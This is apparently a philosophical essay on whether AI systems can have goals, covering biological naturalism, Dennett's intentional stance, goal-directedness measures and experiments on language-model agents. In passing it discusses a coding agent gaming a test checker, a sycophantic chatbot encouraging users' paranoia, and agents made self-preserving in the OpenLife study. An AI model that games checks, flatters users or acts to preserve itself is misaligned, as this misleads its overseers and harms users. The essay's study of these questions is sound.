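Biological naturalism, as Seth uses the term, is the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle used the name earlier for a slightly different view. Seth starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to regulate quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen. He suggests that emotions and moods feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going. The regulation extends down into individual cells, which continually rebuild themselves, so there may be no dividing line between the living material and the mental process.

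Seth (*The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, 2026) admits that this is still a minority view and that he has no conclusive argument for it. Godfrey-Smith (*Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, 2025) welcomes a more biological account of consciousness but thinks the emphasis on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner (*Defining Biological Naturalism*) argues that most of the properties Seth relies on might not be unique to living systems. Eric Schwitzgebel (*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*) finds that it is often unclear which property computers are supposed to lack, or why lacking it would matter.

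Even if all of these objections failed, the argument wouldn't show that machines can't have goals. Seth says his positive arguments apply specifically to consciousness, not to the brain's functions in general. He grants that computers play a version of chess. In the 2026 essay, he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and says it is reasonable to credit AI systems with some of it. Jaeger's conclusion that machines have no goals of their own is independent of Seth's conclusion that today's machines are unlikely to be conscious.

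### From no survival drive to no preferences

Suleyman infers that language models lack the biological basis from which "preferences, sentience and conscious experience are generally understood to arise", because they have no "homeostatic imperatives", or survival drive. Homeostasis is the regulation of a body's internal state within the limits that life requires. Suleyman cites Seth, whose argument is about sentience and conscious experience, and extends it to preferences, which need not involve any experience.

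The premise is reasonable for a language model on its own, which does nothing to cool its chips or repair its weights. But Suleyman's conclusion that models have no preferences also assumes that preferences can come only from this kind of drive. Animal preferences may well have started that way, but training could be another source, since it can shape which outcomes a network steers towards without giving the network anything to keep stable. If a preference has to be a felt liking, he may be right that models have none. If it is a lasting tendency to bring about one outcome over another, a model could have preferences without the drive, and finding out would require looking at what it does.

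In Suleyman's own essay, some of the escaped agents were running out of their token budget, the amount of text they could still process. He reports that coordinating agents sent them to run experiments that would help the rest, and told one to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". He calls this self-sacrifice. An agent that spends its last tokens on experiments for the others can't be guided by a drive to survive, yet its behaviour is still organised around an outcome. The episode shows that a system can pursue a goal without a survival drive, though not that the agents had preferences of their own, because their goal, a benchmark score, was assigned to them.

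*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that something like self-preservation would follow from having goals, rather than the reverse, because a system with long-term goals must keep track of its own continued operation to achieve them.

### Goals that serve no bodily need

Human goals can also have little to do with survival. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly in secret, on a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that certain equations have no solutions in whole numbers. His body's needs did not depend on whether the theorem was true. Jaeger discusses only the closest cases, self-sacrifice and suicide, in a footnote, and neither of his explanations fits Wiles's work. He says that organisms that sacrifice themselves mostly do so to benefit relatives or others of their kind, and that human suicide is an exception that takes considerable effort against the survival instinct.

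A defender might say that curiosity evolved because it helped people's ancestors find food and avoid danger, and that mathematics is a late by-product. This plausibly explains how people became able to have such goals, but it doesn't make a proof a bodily need. If a need can lead to a goal that is no longer about that need, then the need is part of how the goal arose, and a machine might acquire a similar goal in a different way. A better reply is that the proof mattered to Wiles because things can matter to him, and they can matter to him because he is alive. The example doesn't refute this, but the reply applies only to goals whose outcome matters to whoever has them.

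Another complaint is that the argument excludes machines by definition. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) reserve the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, a class that arguably contains only organisms at present. They call language-model agents "agentic", meaning that they appear to have agency. If agency just means biological self-production, no behaviour by an AI system could count as evidence of it, and knowing that the system isn't an agent doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

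One reason for the strict definition is that looser ones, as Gardner and Baulin point out, have included thermostats and even soap bubbles. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, add flames and hurricanes, which can also maintain a stable pattern. In their account, organisms differ from thermostats in where their purpose comes from. A user or designer gives a thermostat its function, while a part of an organism has a function because it helps keep the whole organism going, including the part itself.

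But López-Díaz and Gershenson also criticise biologists who treat agency as a basic property of life. Unless these biologists can say which kind of organisation produces agency and how to test for it, they risk something close to vitalism, the old belief in a special life force. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not think that having a purpose from within is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. If what matters is organisation, someone might be able to build a machine that has it.

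### Machines with needs of their own

Man and Damasio (2019) observed in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open the question "whose goals?" As an answer, they proposed a machine that has to keep its own internal state within safe limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how this might work. Engineers would build a robot from soft materials with embedded sensors. A cut through its "skin" could threaten what lies underneath, and the robot would detect the damage and start a repair. Man and Damasio expected such a robot's basic goals to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

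In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a software version, a neural network whose classifications raised or lowered its own vulnerable internal states, so that its mistakes could harm its ability to function. They then changed which labels went with which data while the network was learning. Vulnerability made the network better at adapting, and the advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

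So an artificial need can measurably change how a system learns. It is less clear that the damage was bad *for* the network, since the researchers had written the rule that turned mistakes into damage and could have deleted it. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) nonetheless treats precariousness as a condition that engineers can build in and inspect. A system is precarious, in the paper's sense, if its continuation is uncertain and has consequences for the system. The paper attributes precariousness to homeostatic agents but not to the persistent personal assistants that now run on language models.

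Jaeger would object that none of these systems makes its own parts. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar objection, that language models depend on machines and code they didn't make. It replies that people often wrongly assume self-replication requires building oneself entirely from scratch. Organisms don't do that either, since humans can't make their own vitamin C. Still, a person turns food into muscle and nerve, and nothing comparable happens in a data centre, so the difference, though one of degree, is very large.

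### A bacterium, a thermostat and an agent with a budget

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in short, fairly straight runs. Between runs it tumbles, which points it in a new random direction. It is too small to compare the sugar at its front and back reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Chemical changes to its receptors serve as a brief memory. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the sugar. It uses the sugar for energy and to build new parts, including receptors and pieces of the motors that drive it. Jaeger thinks this self-maintenance makes finding sugar the bacterium's own goal.

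But even bacteria don't always steer towards what they need. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that they also swim towards some chemicals they can't use as food. The need for energy explains why the steering mechanism evolved, but at any moment the bacterium follows the signal from its receptors. In this respect it resembles the coding agent that learned to satisfy the checker.

A thermostat set to 20°C measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. If the room falls to 12°C, the people in it suffer, but the thermostat is unharmed, and if its owner sets it to 15°C, it will maintain that temperature just as well. Suppose an engineer powers it from a strip that produces electricity only while the room is warm. The thermostat would then lose power if it let the room go cold, so its operation would depend on its success. Most people would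 not say that it has begun to want warmth. If they are right, a system whose operation depends on its success does not necessarily have a stake in the outcome. It must at least do something to keep itself in working order.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give AI agents more of the conditions that living things face. They ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with long-term memory, a fixed monthly budget and no assigned task. Each call to the model used up part of the budget, and the researchers counted running out as death. One agent at first woke every five minutes, and on some nights dozens of wake-ups used most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote the file describing who it was to open with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". When budgets fell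 and ways of earning money failed, the agents changed strategy, for instance by posting less and cultivating relationships. The researchers also recorded an agent's first income from outside the project.

Like the bacterium, these agents had a resource that ran down, a memory, and behaviour that changed when the resource was short. But they had a lot of help in becoming self-preserving. Masumori and colleagues removed or reversed the platform's default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. They also repaired failures, created accounts and added tools during the run. The agents could find out about the experiment, and their underlying model had learned from human writing, which is full of characters trying to stay alive. The researchers call the run a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment, and don't claim to have created life.

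The researchers can also top up an agent's budget after it has "died", and the agent can then resume from its files. Jaeger takes this kind of restart as a sign that nothing was at stake, but a bacterium can also resume after years in a laboratory freezer, where it does almost nothing to maintain itself. A firmer difference is that a starving bacterium breaks down its own proteins for fuel and eventually can't recover, while nothing in the agent decays when its budget falls.

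### Where the objective comes from

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. This definition requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence. Shkolnikov thinks bacteria and Venus flytraps can qualify because they have biological objectives and a persistent internal state that their surroundings don't fully determine.

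To test whether language models keep a lasting state, Shkolnikov told two of them to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and to reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Every run up to that point had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so there was no secret choice to report. When he wrote a secret choice into the text beforehand, the models kept to it, giving it about 99.9% of the probability. This doesn't rule out learned goals, which would be in the weights and so would be the same in every run.

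An agent's notes and objectives are often part of the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and can send it back to work after a failure. Shkolnikov proposes removing the harness to see what remains. If the agent stops persisting with its task, the persistence came from the harness. If the model carries on, that proves little by itself, because a model with no objective also keeps producing text until it generates a token that ends it. In OpenLife, the budget, wake-up schedule and memory are outside the model, so removing them would remove most of the agent's apparent need. One could object that the agent is the model and harness together, just as a bacterium is more than its DNA. The lasting state would then be inside the agent, and the remaining question would be who supplied the objective.

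Shkolnikov sets a very demanding standard for when an objective is a system's own, because he treats objectives from training as external, along with those from prompts and harnesses. Natural selection is just as external to any particular bacterium, so he needs to explain why selection can give a bacterium its own objective while training can't give a network one. He suggests that learning through interaction with the physical world might make the difference, but concedes that this alone may not give a machine its own objective.

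## The view that a goal is whatever best explains behaviour

Jaeger and Shkolnikov think that whether an objective is a system's own depends on where it came from. Dennett started by asking what people gain by attributing an objective to a system. In his view, if people can predict a machine's behaviour well by assuming that it wants something, then it does want that thing, in the only sense in which people want things too.

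Philosophers call this position interpretationism or interpretivism. Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes a bold form of it, which he finds in the writings of Dennett and Donald Davidson. In this form, someone's beliefs and desires are exactly what an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being, would judge them to be. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains that the theory requires neither consciousness nor any particular kind of internal state, so even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires.

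### One chess program, predicted in three ways

Dennett introduced the idea in 1971 with the example of a chess-playing computer. Suppose an observer wants to predict the computer's next move when its queen is under attack and only one move would save the queen.

She could take the *physical stance* and use the laws of physics. She would measure the voltage in every transistor and calculate how the currents will flow until a move appears on the screen. This works in principle for any physical object, including a damaged machine, but the calculation would take far longer than the game.

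She could take the *design stance* and assume that the machine works as its makers intended. If she has read the program, she knows that it chooses moves much as Deep Blue did but searches only four moves ahead. She can work through its steps herself without knowing anything about transistors. People take the design stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at seven.

Or she could take the *intentional stance*, which ignores the program as well. She assumes that the machine wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and she asks what a player with that desire and that knowledge ought to do. It ought to save the queen. The prediction takes her a few seconds, and it would be the same for a different program or for Kasparov. ("Intentional" comes from intentionality here, so it covers beliefs and desires in general.)

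The intentional stance is quick because it assumes that the program will play competently, so its predictions are wrong when the program doesn't. A program that looks only four moves ahead will fall into a trap that closes five moves ahead, and only someone who knows the program's design will predict this. The observer also can't predict which move a much stronger program will find, although she can predict that she will lose.

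Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. This gives him an answer to Searle's complaint that Deep Blue's symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays. An observer who read them as baseball plays would have predicted nothing, unless she invented a version of baseball with exactly the structure of chess, which would just be chess with different names.

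### List's three conditions

Many people think this makes agency depend too much on the observer. The philosopher Christian List shares that worry in *Can AI systems have free will?*, although he keeps most of Dennett's method. For List, the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent, but it isn't what makes the system one. He compares it to a driving licence, which is good evidence that its holder can drive but doesn't give them the ability. Their views are closer than this suggests, because Dennett later described beliefs and desires as real patterns in behaviour, which someone who tracked only the physics would miss.

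List argues that free will requires three things. *Intentional agency* means acting in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how the agent wants them to be. *Alternative possibilities* means having more than one course of action to choose from. *Causal control* means that the agent's beliefs and desires make the difference to the action.

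The coding agent that has to fix the postage function seems to have something that works like a belief, that the function returns 9 euros where 12 are due, and something that works like a desire, for the test to pass. A sceptic would say that training only taught the agent to produce probable or rewarded text. List replies that an accurate picture of the situation helps produce such text, so states that work like beliefs could arise as a by-product. He treats whether they do as mostly a question for experiments.

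The agent also seems to have alternatives, since it could repair the rounding, add a special case or edit the test. But if its developers have turned off random sampling, the weights and the text so far determine every token it writes. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one continuation is possible given the exact value of every number in the computer, but all three are possible given only what an explanation in terms of goals would mention, such as the task, the bug and the available tools. He thinks the same is true of people, whose neurons may be just as deterministic. Requiring alternatives adds little to the first condition, though, because List also argues that explaining behaviour by goals already assumes the agent had options.

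Causal control is easier to test. When List raises his arm to vote in a committee, his intention to vote yes controls the movement if he would have kept his arm down without it, and would still have raised his arm with it in slightly different circumstances. An engineer could run the coding agent again without the request to fix the test, and see whether it leaves the function alone. She could then restore the request, reword it and rename the files, and see whether the agent still makes the repair. Passing both tests would show that the agent's assigned goal controls what it does. To show the same for a learned goal, she would have to keep the request fixed and change the training or the weights.

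One objection is that AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. List compares this to hibernation, since an animal that is dormant all winter is still an agent in spring. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. He doesn't claim that any current system has free will, and he regards consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

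### A formula for goal-directedness

List's method leaves people to judge which explanation of a system is best. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned part of that judgement into a calculation, which they also based on Dennett. It starts from a guess about the goal, in the form of a *utility function* that gives each outcome a number for how good it would be. It then compares two ways of predicting the system's choices. One is to guess uniformly, giving every option the same probability. The other is to assume a noisy maximiser, which favours options with high utility but sometimes picks others. For a single decision, the score is

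MEG = maxᵦ E( log πᵦ(D | S) − log(1/n) )

and the noisy maximiser's probabilities are

πᵦ(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and the symbols have these meanings:

- S is the situation the system faces and D is the option it chooses; s and d are particular values of them.
- n is the number of options, so log(1/n) is the log of the probability that uniform guessing gives to any choice.
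- U(d, s) is the utility to expect from choosing d in situation s.
- β sets how reliably the noisy maximiser picks the better option. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes.
- πᵦ(d | s) is the probability that the noisy maximiser chooses d in situation s. The sum Σ runs over all the options d′ and makes the probabilities add up to one.
- E is the average over the situations the system meets and the choices it actually makes.
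- maxᵦ means that the calculation uses whichever β predicts those choices best.

For a series of decisions, the full formula adds up these terms, and the utility of each option must account for later choices. Adjusting β allows a clumsy system to count as having a goal. The noisy maximiser is also the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, so predicting with it requires as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill.

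MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best β is about 1.10, because the noisy maximiser then also goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.33. Uniform guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms).

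| How often the mouse picks the cheese | Best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (at random) | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.37 |

The score measures evidence. If the mouse finds the cheese in nine trials out of ten, that record is about 40 times more probable under the noisy maximiser than under uniform guessing. The formula also allows β to be negative, which explains the last row of the table, since a mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten is clearly responding to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

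They tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. The more often the agent acted at random, the lower it scored. Calculating the score may be impractical for a large system. It also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

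### What would ChatGPT want?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* They hold that ChatGPT has a belief or desire if the best theory of its behaviour includes it, much as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them. On their version, such a desire is real even if no separate part of the network corresponds to it.

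On this view, we can find out what ChatGPT wants by comparing how well different hypotheses predict its behaviour. The hypothesis that it wants to predict text suits a network that has completed only the first stage of training. After further training, ChatGPT usually answers questions and refuses some requests, so a desire to help people without doing harm predicts its behaviour better. But that hypothesis poorly predicted the behaviour of the sycophantic version that encouraged users' paranoid thinking. A desire for the user's approval would have predicted that behaviour and most of the ordinary helpfulness too. So different versions of ChatGPT may have different goals, and the company that makes it may not know in advance what they are.

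In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) uses "desire" to mean wanting something, without implying strong emotion, and asks which beliefs and desires, if any, explain a model's replies. There may be none, because a model might respond so differently to small changes in wording that no desire would predict its behaviour for long. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation, and reach only a tentative answer. Under interpretationism, whether a model has goals is a question for experiments on that model, which might show that it wants nothing.

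### Thermostats pass the test

The most common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes goals to too many things. An observer can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder, so the view implies that the thermostat has that desire and that belief. Searle found this consequence unacceptable.

The formula has the same problem. A thermostat either turns the heating on or off. If it always picks the option that brings the room closer to 20°C, it scores 0.69 nats per decision, the highest possible with two options. Over 200 decisions that comes to about 139 nats. A chess program that played a perfect game of forty moves, with thirty legal moves and a single best one each time, would score about 136. The measure does exclude thermometers. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any utility it can't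 affect, and a thermometer doesn't affect the temperature.

One response is to require more than successful interpretation. *AI Wellbeing* follows the philosopher William Child in distinguishing pure interpretationism, which might give even thermometers beliefs and desires, from supplemented versions, which add further conditions. The paper concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable version. That would suit people who want to exclude thermostats but include language agents, but it depends on which conditions a theory may reasonably add. A requirement that the system be alive, for example, would exclude language agents too.

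List has a better response, which is to credit a system with choice only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than a description that mentions no goals. A thermostat follows the rule "heat when the room is below 20°C", and adding a desire to that rule explains nothing more. The formula doesn't test for this because it compares the goal only with uniform guessing, which is a very weak alternative. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and others, which MacDermott and colleagues mention, is closer to List's comparison. It estimates the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent and not "just a device".

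List treats a chess computer like the thermostat, because a fixed rule takes it from each position to the next. This is less convincing, because only someone who can run the program has access to the rule. List also concedes in a footnote that the rule may not get rid of the goal if it has to refer to the function the program maximises.

When something goes wrong, a goal predicts the coding agent's behaviour better than a list of rules does. If the command that runs the tests fails because a software package is missing, an observer who thinks the agent wants the test to pass will expect it to install the package or find another way to run the test. A list of rules about what the agent does with postage functions wouldn't cover this, and someone would have to add a rule for every new obstacle. The thermostat has no such flexibility. If someone opens a window, it follows its rule and keeps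 the heating on.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose a mouse runs to the cheese every time. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what its goal is. It may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or to secure for later. It may just want to stop being hungry, or it may have learned to look for something yellow. An observer can add a condition to any proposed goal, and if that condition has made no difference so far, the new goal will fit the mouse's behaviour equally well.

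In grid experiments by MacDermott and colleagues, the goal that best explained an agent's behaviour was not the goal the researchers had set. They enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and calculated the best way to reach it each time. As the target grew, the behaviour scored lower for the goal they had set, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead used the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the real one. The researchers knew the real goal because they had set it, but nobody would have that knowledge of a goal that training produced by accident.

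Any behaviour fits some goal. A system that never acts at random perfectly maximises the goal "do exactly what I do", and MacDermott and colleagues accept that scoring a language model against the text it writes would therefore reveal little. They avoid this problem by defining utilities over outcomes in the world, such as where the cheese ends up. But the score then depends on which outcomes the researchers thought to measure, and a system pursuing something they left out can score close to zero.

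Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and that a score describes only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Their examples don't justify so strong a conclusion. Similar questions about people often have answers. If a colleague goes to the canteen every day at noon, she may want food or company, and her friends can find out which by watching what she does when the canteen is empty. Similarly, an experimenter could put a yellow sponge in the maze to test what the mouse is after. Where no possible situation would separate two goals, an interpretationist can say that there is no fact about which one the mouse has, and this doesn't make the mouse's behaviour any harder to predict.

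This view is hard to apply in practice because the important situations are often ones nobody has tried. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof that an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal from its behaviour. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent maximises its utility perfectly and carries its goal over perfectly to new environments, which language-model agents are unlikely to do. The paper also warns that when an agent fails because it lacks ability, an observer could wrongly conclude that it lacks the goal.

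Even knowing an AI's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that is known to choose whichever of two treatments, A or B, does more good on average. In the patients it has seen, A works for two in five and B for three in five, and the AI has learned this correctly. Now it has to treat patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure at a healthy level. The AI's internal picture of the disease might imply that B would work for four in five of these patients and A for one in five, or that A would work for four in five and B for two in five. Both pictures fit everything anyone has observed, so nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

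The example is about beliefs, since the goal stays fixed throughout, but it shows a limit on what an observer can do with any goal she has inferred. The observations still imply that, in the new patients, B is at most 40 percentage points worse than A and at most 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases the same kind of reasoning rules out one option completely, which would be valuable if that option were the dangerous one.

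Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would settle these questions, partly because of an experiment they ran. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't store goals in a form that such a program can find. But the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that raw weights are a poor place to look, because very different weights can carry out the same task. Researchers who study large models more often examine the activity inside a network while it works. MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding a network's inner workings might eventually reveal goals more reliably than behaviour does.

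### Whose goal the score detects

MacDermott and colleagues point out that when an agent does different tasks on instruction, the utility has to include the instruction. A coding agent that fixes postage on Monday and translates a manual on Tuesday would look aimless if scored against either task alone, but it might do very well on both days if scored against "do what the instruction asks". Suleyman could accept that result without changing his mind, since an obedient tool should also score highly on this measure.

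The tool view is harder to defend if a goal nobody assigned predicts the agent's behaviour better than the assigned one. In most tasks, the same option serves both "the function is correct" and "the checker reports success", so the two goals receive the same score. To separate them, an engineer would need cases where they conflict, such as a choice between an honest repair that the checker wrongly rejects and a special case that it accepts. If the agent chose the special case 90% of the time, the goal of satisfying the checker would score 0.37 nats. The goal of a correct function would also score 0.37, because with only two options the formula treats reliably avoiding a goal as goal-directed. With the minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, the goal of a correct function would score −0.37, and the engineer could tell which goal the agent was pursuing.

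Such a result would be good evidence of a learned goal, but it wouldn't show whether the agent endorsed the goal or had any stake in it. A conscript who marches because his officers will shoot him if he stops is easy to predict from his orders, but nobody concludes that the war is his own project. Dennett's survival robot would also score highly, but that wouldn't change the minds of people who think its purposes belong to the person sleeping inside it.

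It is also unclear which thing has the goal. The same model can run thousands of conversations at once, helping one user sue a landlord and another evict a tenant. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which belongs to a particular conversation and its memory rather than to the model or the hardware. This fits assigned goals well, since the postage task exists only in one conversation. But a learned goal would be in the weights that all the conversations share, so a researcher who suspected one would have to look for the same unrequested goal across many conversations with different tasks.

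## What experiments show about the preferences and plans of current models

Researchers can't read a model's learned goals directly from its weights, so they look for the goals' effects. They compare the model's actions with those of a system that pursues the goal perfectly, make the model choose between outcomes, and examine the activity inside the network while it works. The clearest results come from experiments in which researchers assign the goal, because they know what it is.

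### A maze with a useless key

Raghu Arghal and colleagues describe one of the most detailed of these experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to reach a goal on a square grid by moving one cell at a time, and it could see the whole grid as text. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. A standard path-finding program worked out which moves lay on a shortest route.

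About 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model was therefore responding to where the goal was, not following a habit such as drifting towards one corner.

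The researchers then added a key. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, so fetching the key was an instrumental goal, something worth doing only because it helped to reach the exit. The model fetched the key and reached the exit in every run. In other grids the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes on these grids, under 3% of all moves, but 75% of the mistakes took it towards the key. (A wrong move picked at random would often bring it nearer to the key too, so this figure is less striking than it sounds.)

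A third set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games. If so, training had given it a tendency to go after something nobody had asked it to collect. This is a weak example of what a learned goal might look like, and "distraction" may be a better word, since the model ignored the useless key in most runs when the key lay off its route. One way to test this would be to move the key progressively further away and measure how long a detour the model makes for it.

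### What the probes recovered

The researchers also trained *probes*, small programs that each read one kind of information from a network's internal activity. They recorded this activity just before the model started writing out its reasoning and again just after it finished. They trained the first probe to take a recording and a cell's coordinates and tell whether the cell was a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position.

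The probe classified roughly 70% of cells correctly, enough to produce a rough map. It nearly always labelled the goal cell correctly, but it also labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal. Its top predictions for the positions of the goal and the model were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It identified walls poorly. A simpler probe, limited to weighted sums of the recorded numbers, classified only 39% of cells correctly on grids where the better one reached 76%.

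This map helps explain some of the model's errors. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. In those cases the model may have been heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were. However, the real grid still predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did in nearly every condition. The researchers think this is because they had to reduce each blurred patch to a single cell before calculating a route.

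A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. It got the next move right 66% of the time using recordings from after the reasoning, compared with 42% using recordings from before it. The recordings from before the reasoning worked better for longer sequences, but even with those the probe got the first five moves all correct only 7.3% of the time.

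The 7.3% success rate is far above the roughly one in a thousand expected from picking five moves at random, but the probe may not be reading a plan. A model that has just moved right will often move right again, and the probe could have learned this pattern from its training examples. The evidence is good that the network holds information about its next move before it writes anything, but much weaker that it holds a plan of five or more moves.

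Neither probe shows that the model *uses* the information the probe can read. To test whether it does, the researchers copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the model was elsewhere on the grid. The model's moves did not change when they replaced the activity in a single layer (one stage of the network's computation) at the places where the probes had worked. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid. Whether the recovered map and plans cause the model's moves is still unknown.

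### Unable or unwilling

Arghal and colleagues also tried covering parts of the grid with fog. Both GPT-OSS-20B and a much stronger model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, doubled back needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. The researchers set this version aside because they could not easily tell whether the models lacked the ability or weren't pursuing the goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had proposed a way to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given. Their score is

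GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues' formula doesn't correct for ability, so a model with weak abilities can score low even when it uses them fully.

It is difficult to determine what result a model would get if it used its full ability. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first had the model only measure blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

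The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two random blocks make a tower of about 15 centimetres. Suppose the simulated builder averages 17 centimetres and the model averages 16.5. The model's score is then 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects the model and not only the task.

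The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models far weaker than today's, so the scores are poor evidence about current systems. They also assumed that a model makes a full effort when given a subtask on its own. If it doesn't, they will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a low score might be due to another goal. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Because the score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, a model that makes little effort might look like a poor tool when it is actually pursuing a goal it learned in training.

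### Do a model's choices form a ranking?

Researchers can look for preferences that nobody assigned by giving a model no task except to choose. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the order reversed and combined the answers.

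One test was whether the models' choices were circular. A model that prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot has no consistent ranking of the three. Choosing at random would make a quarter of all triples circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were.

The researchers then tried to describe all of a model's choices with one scale. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

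P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

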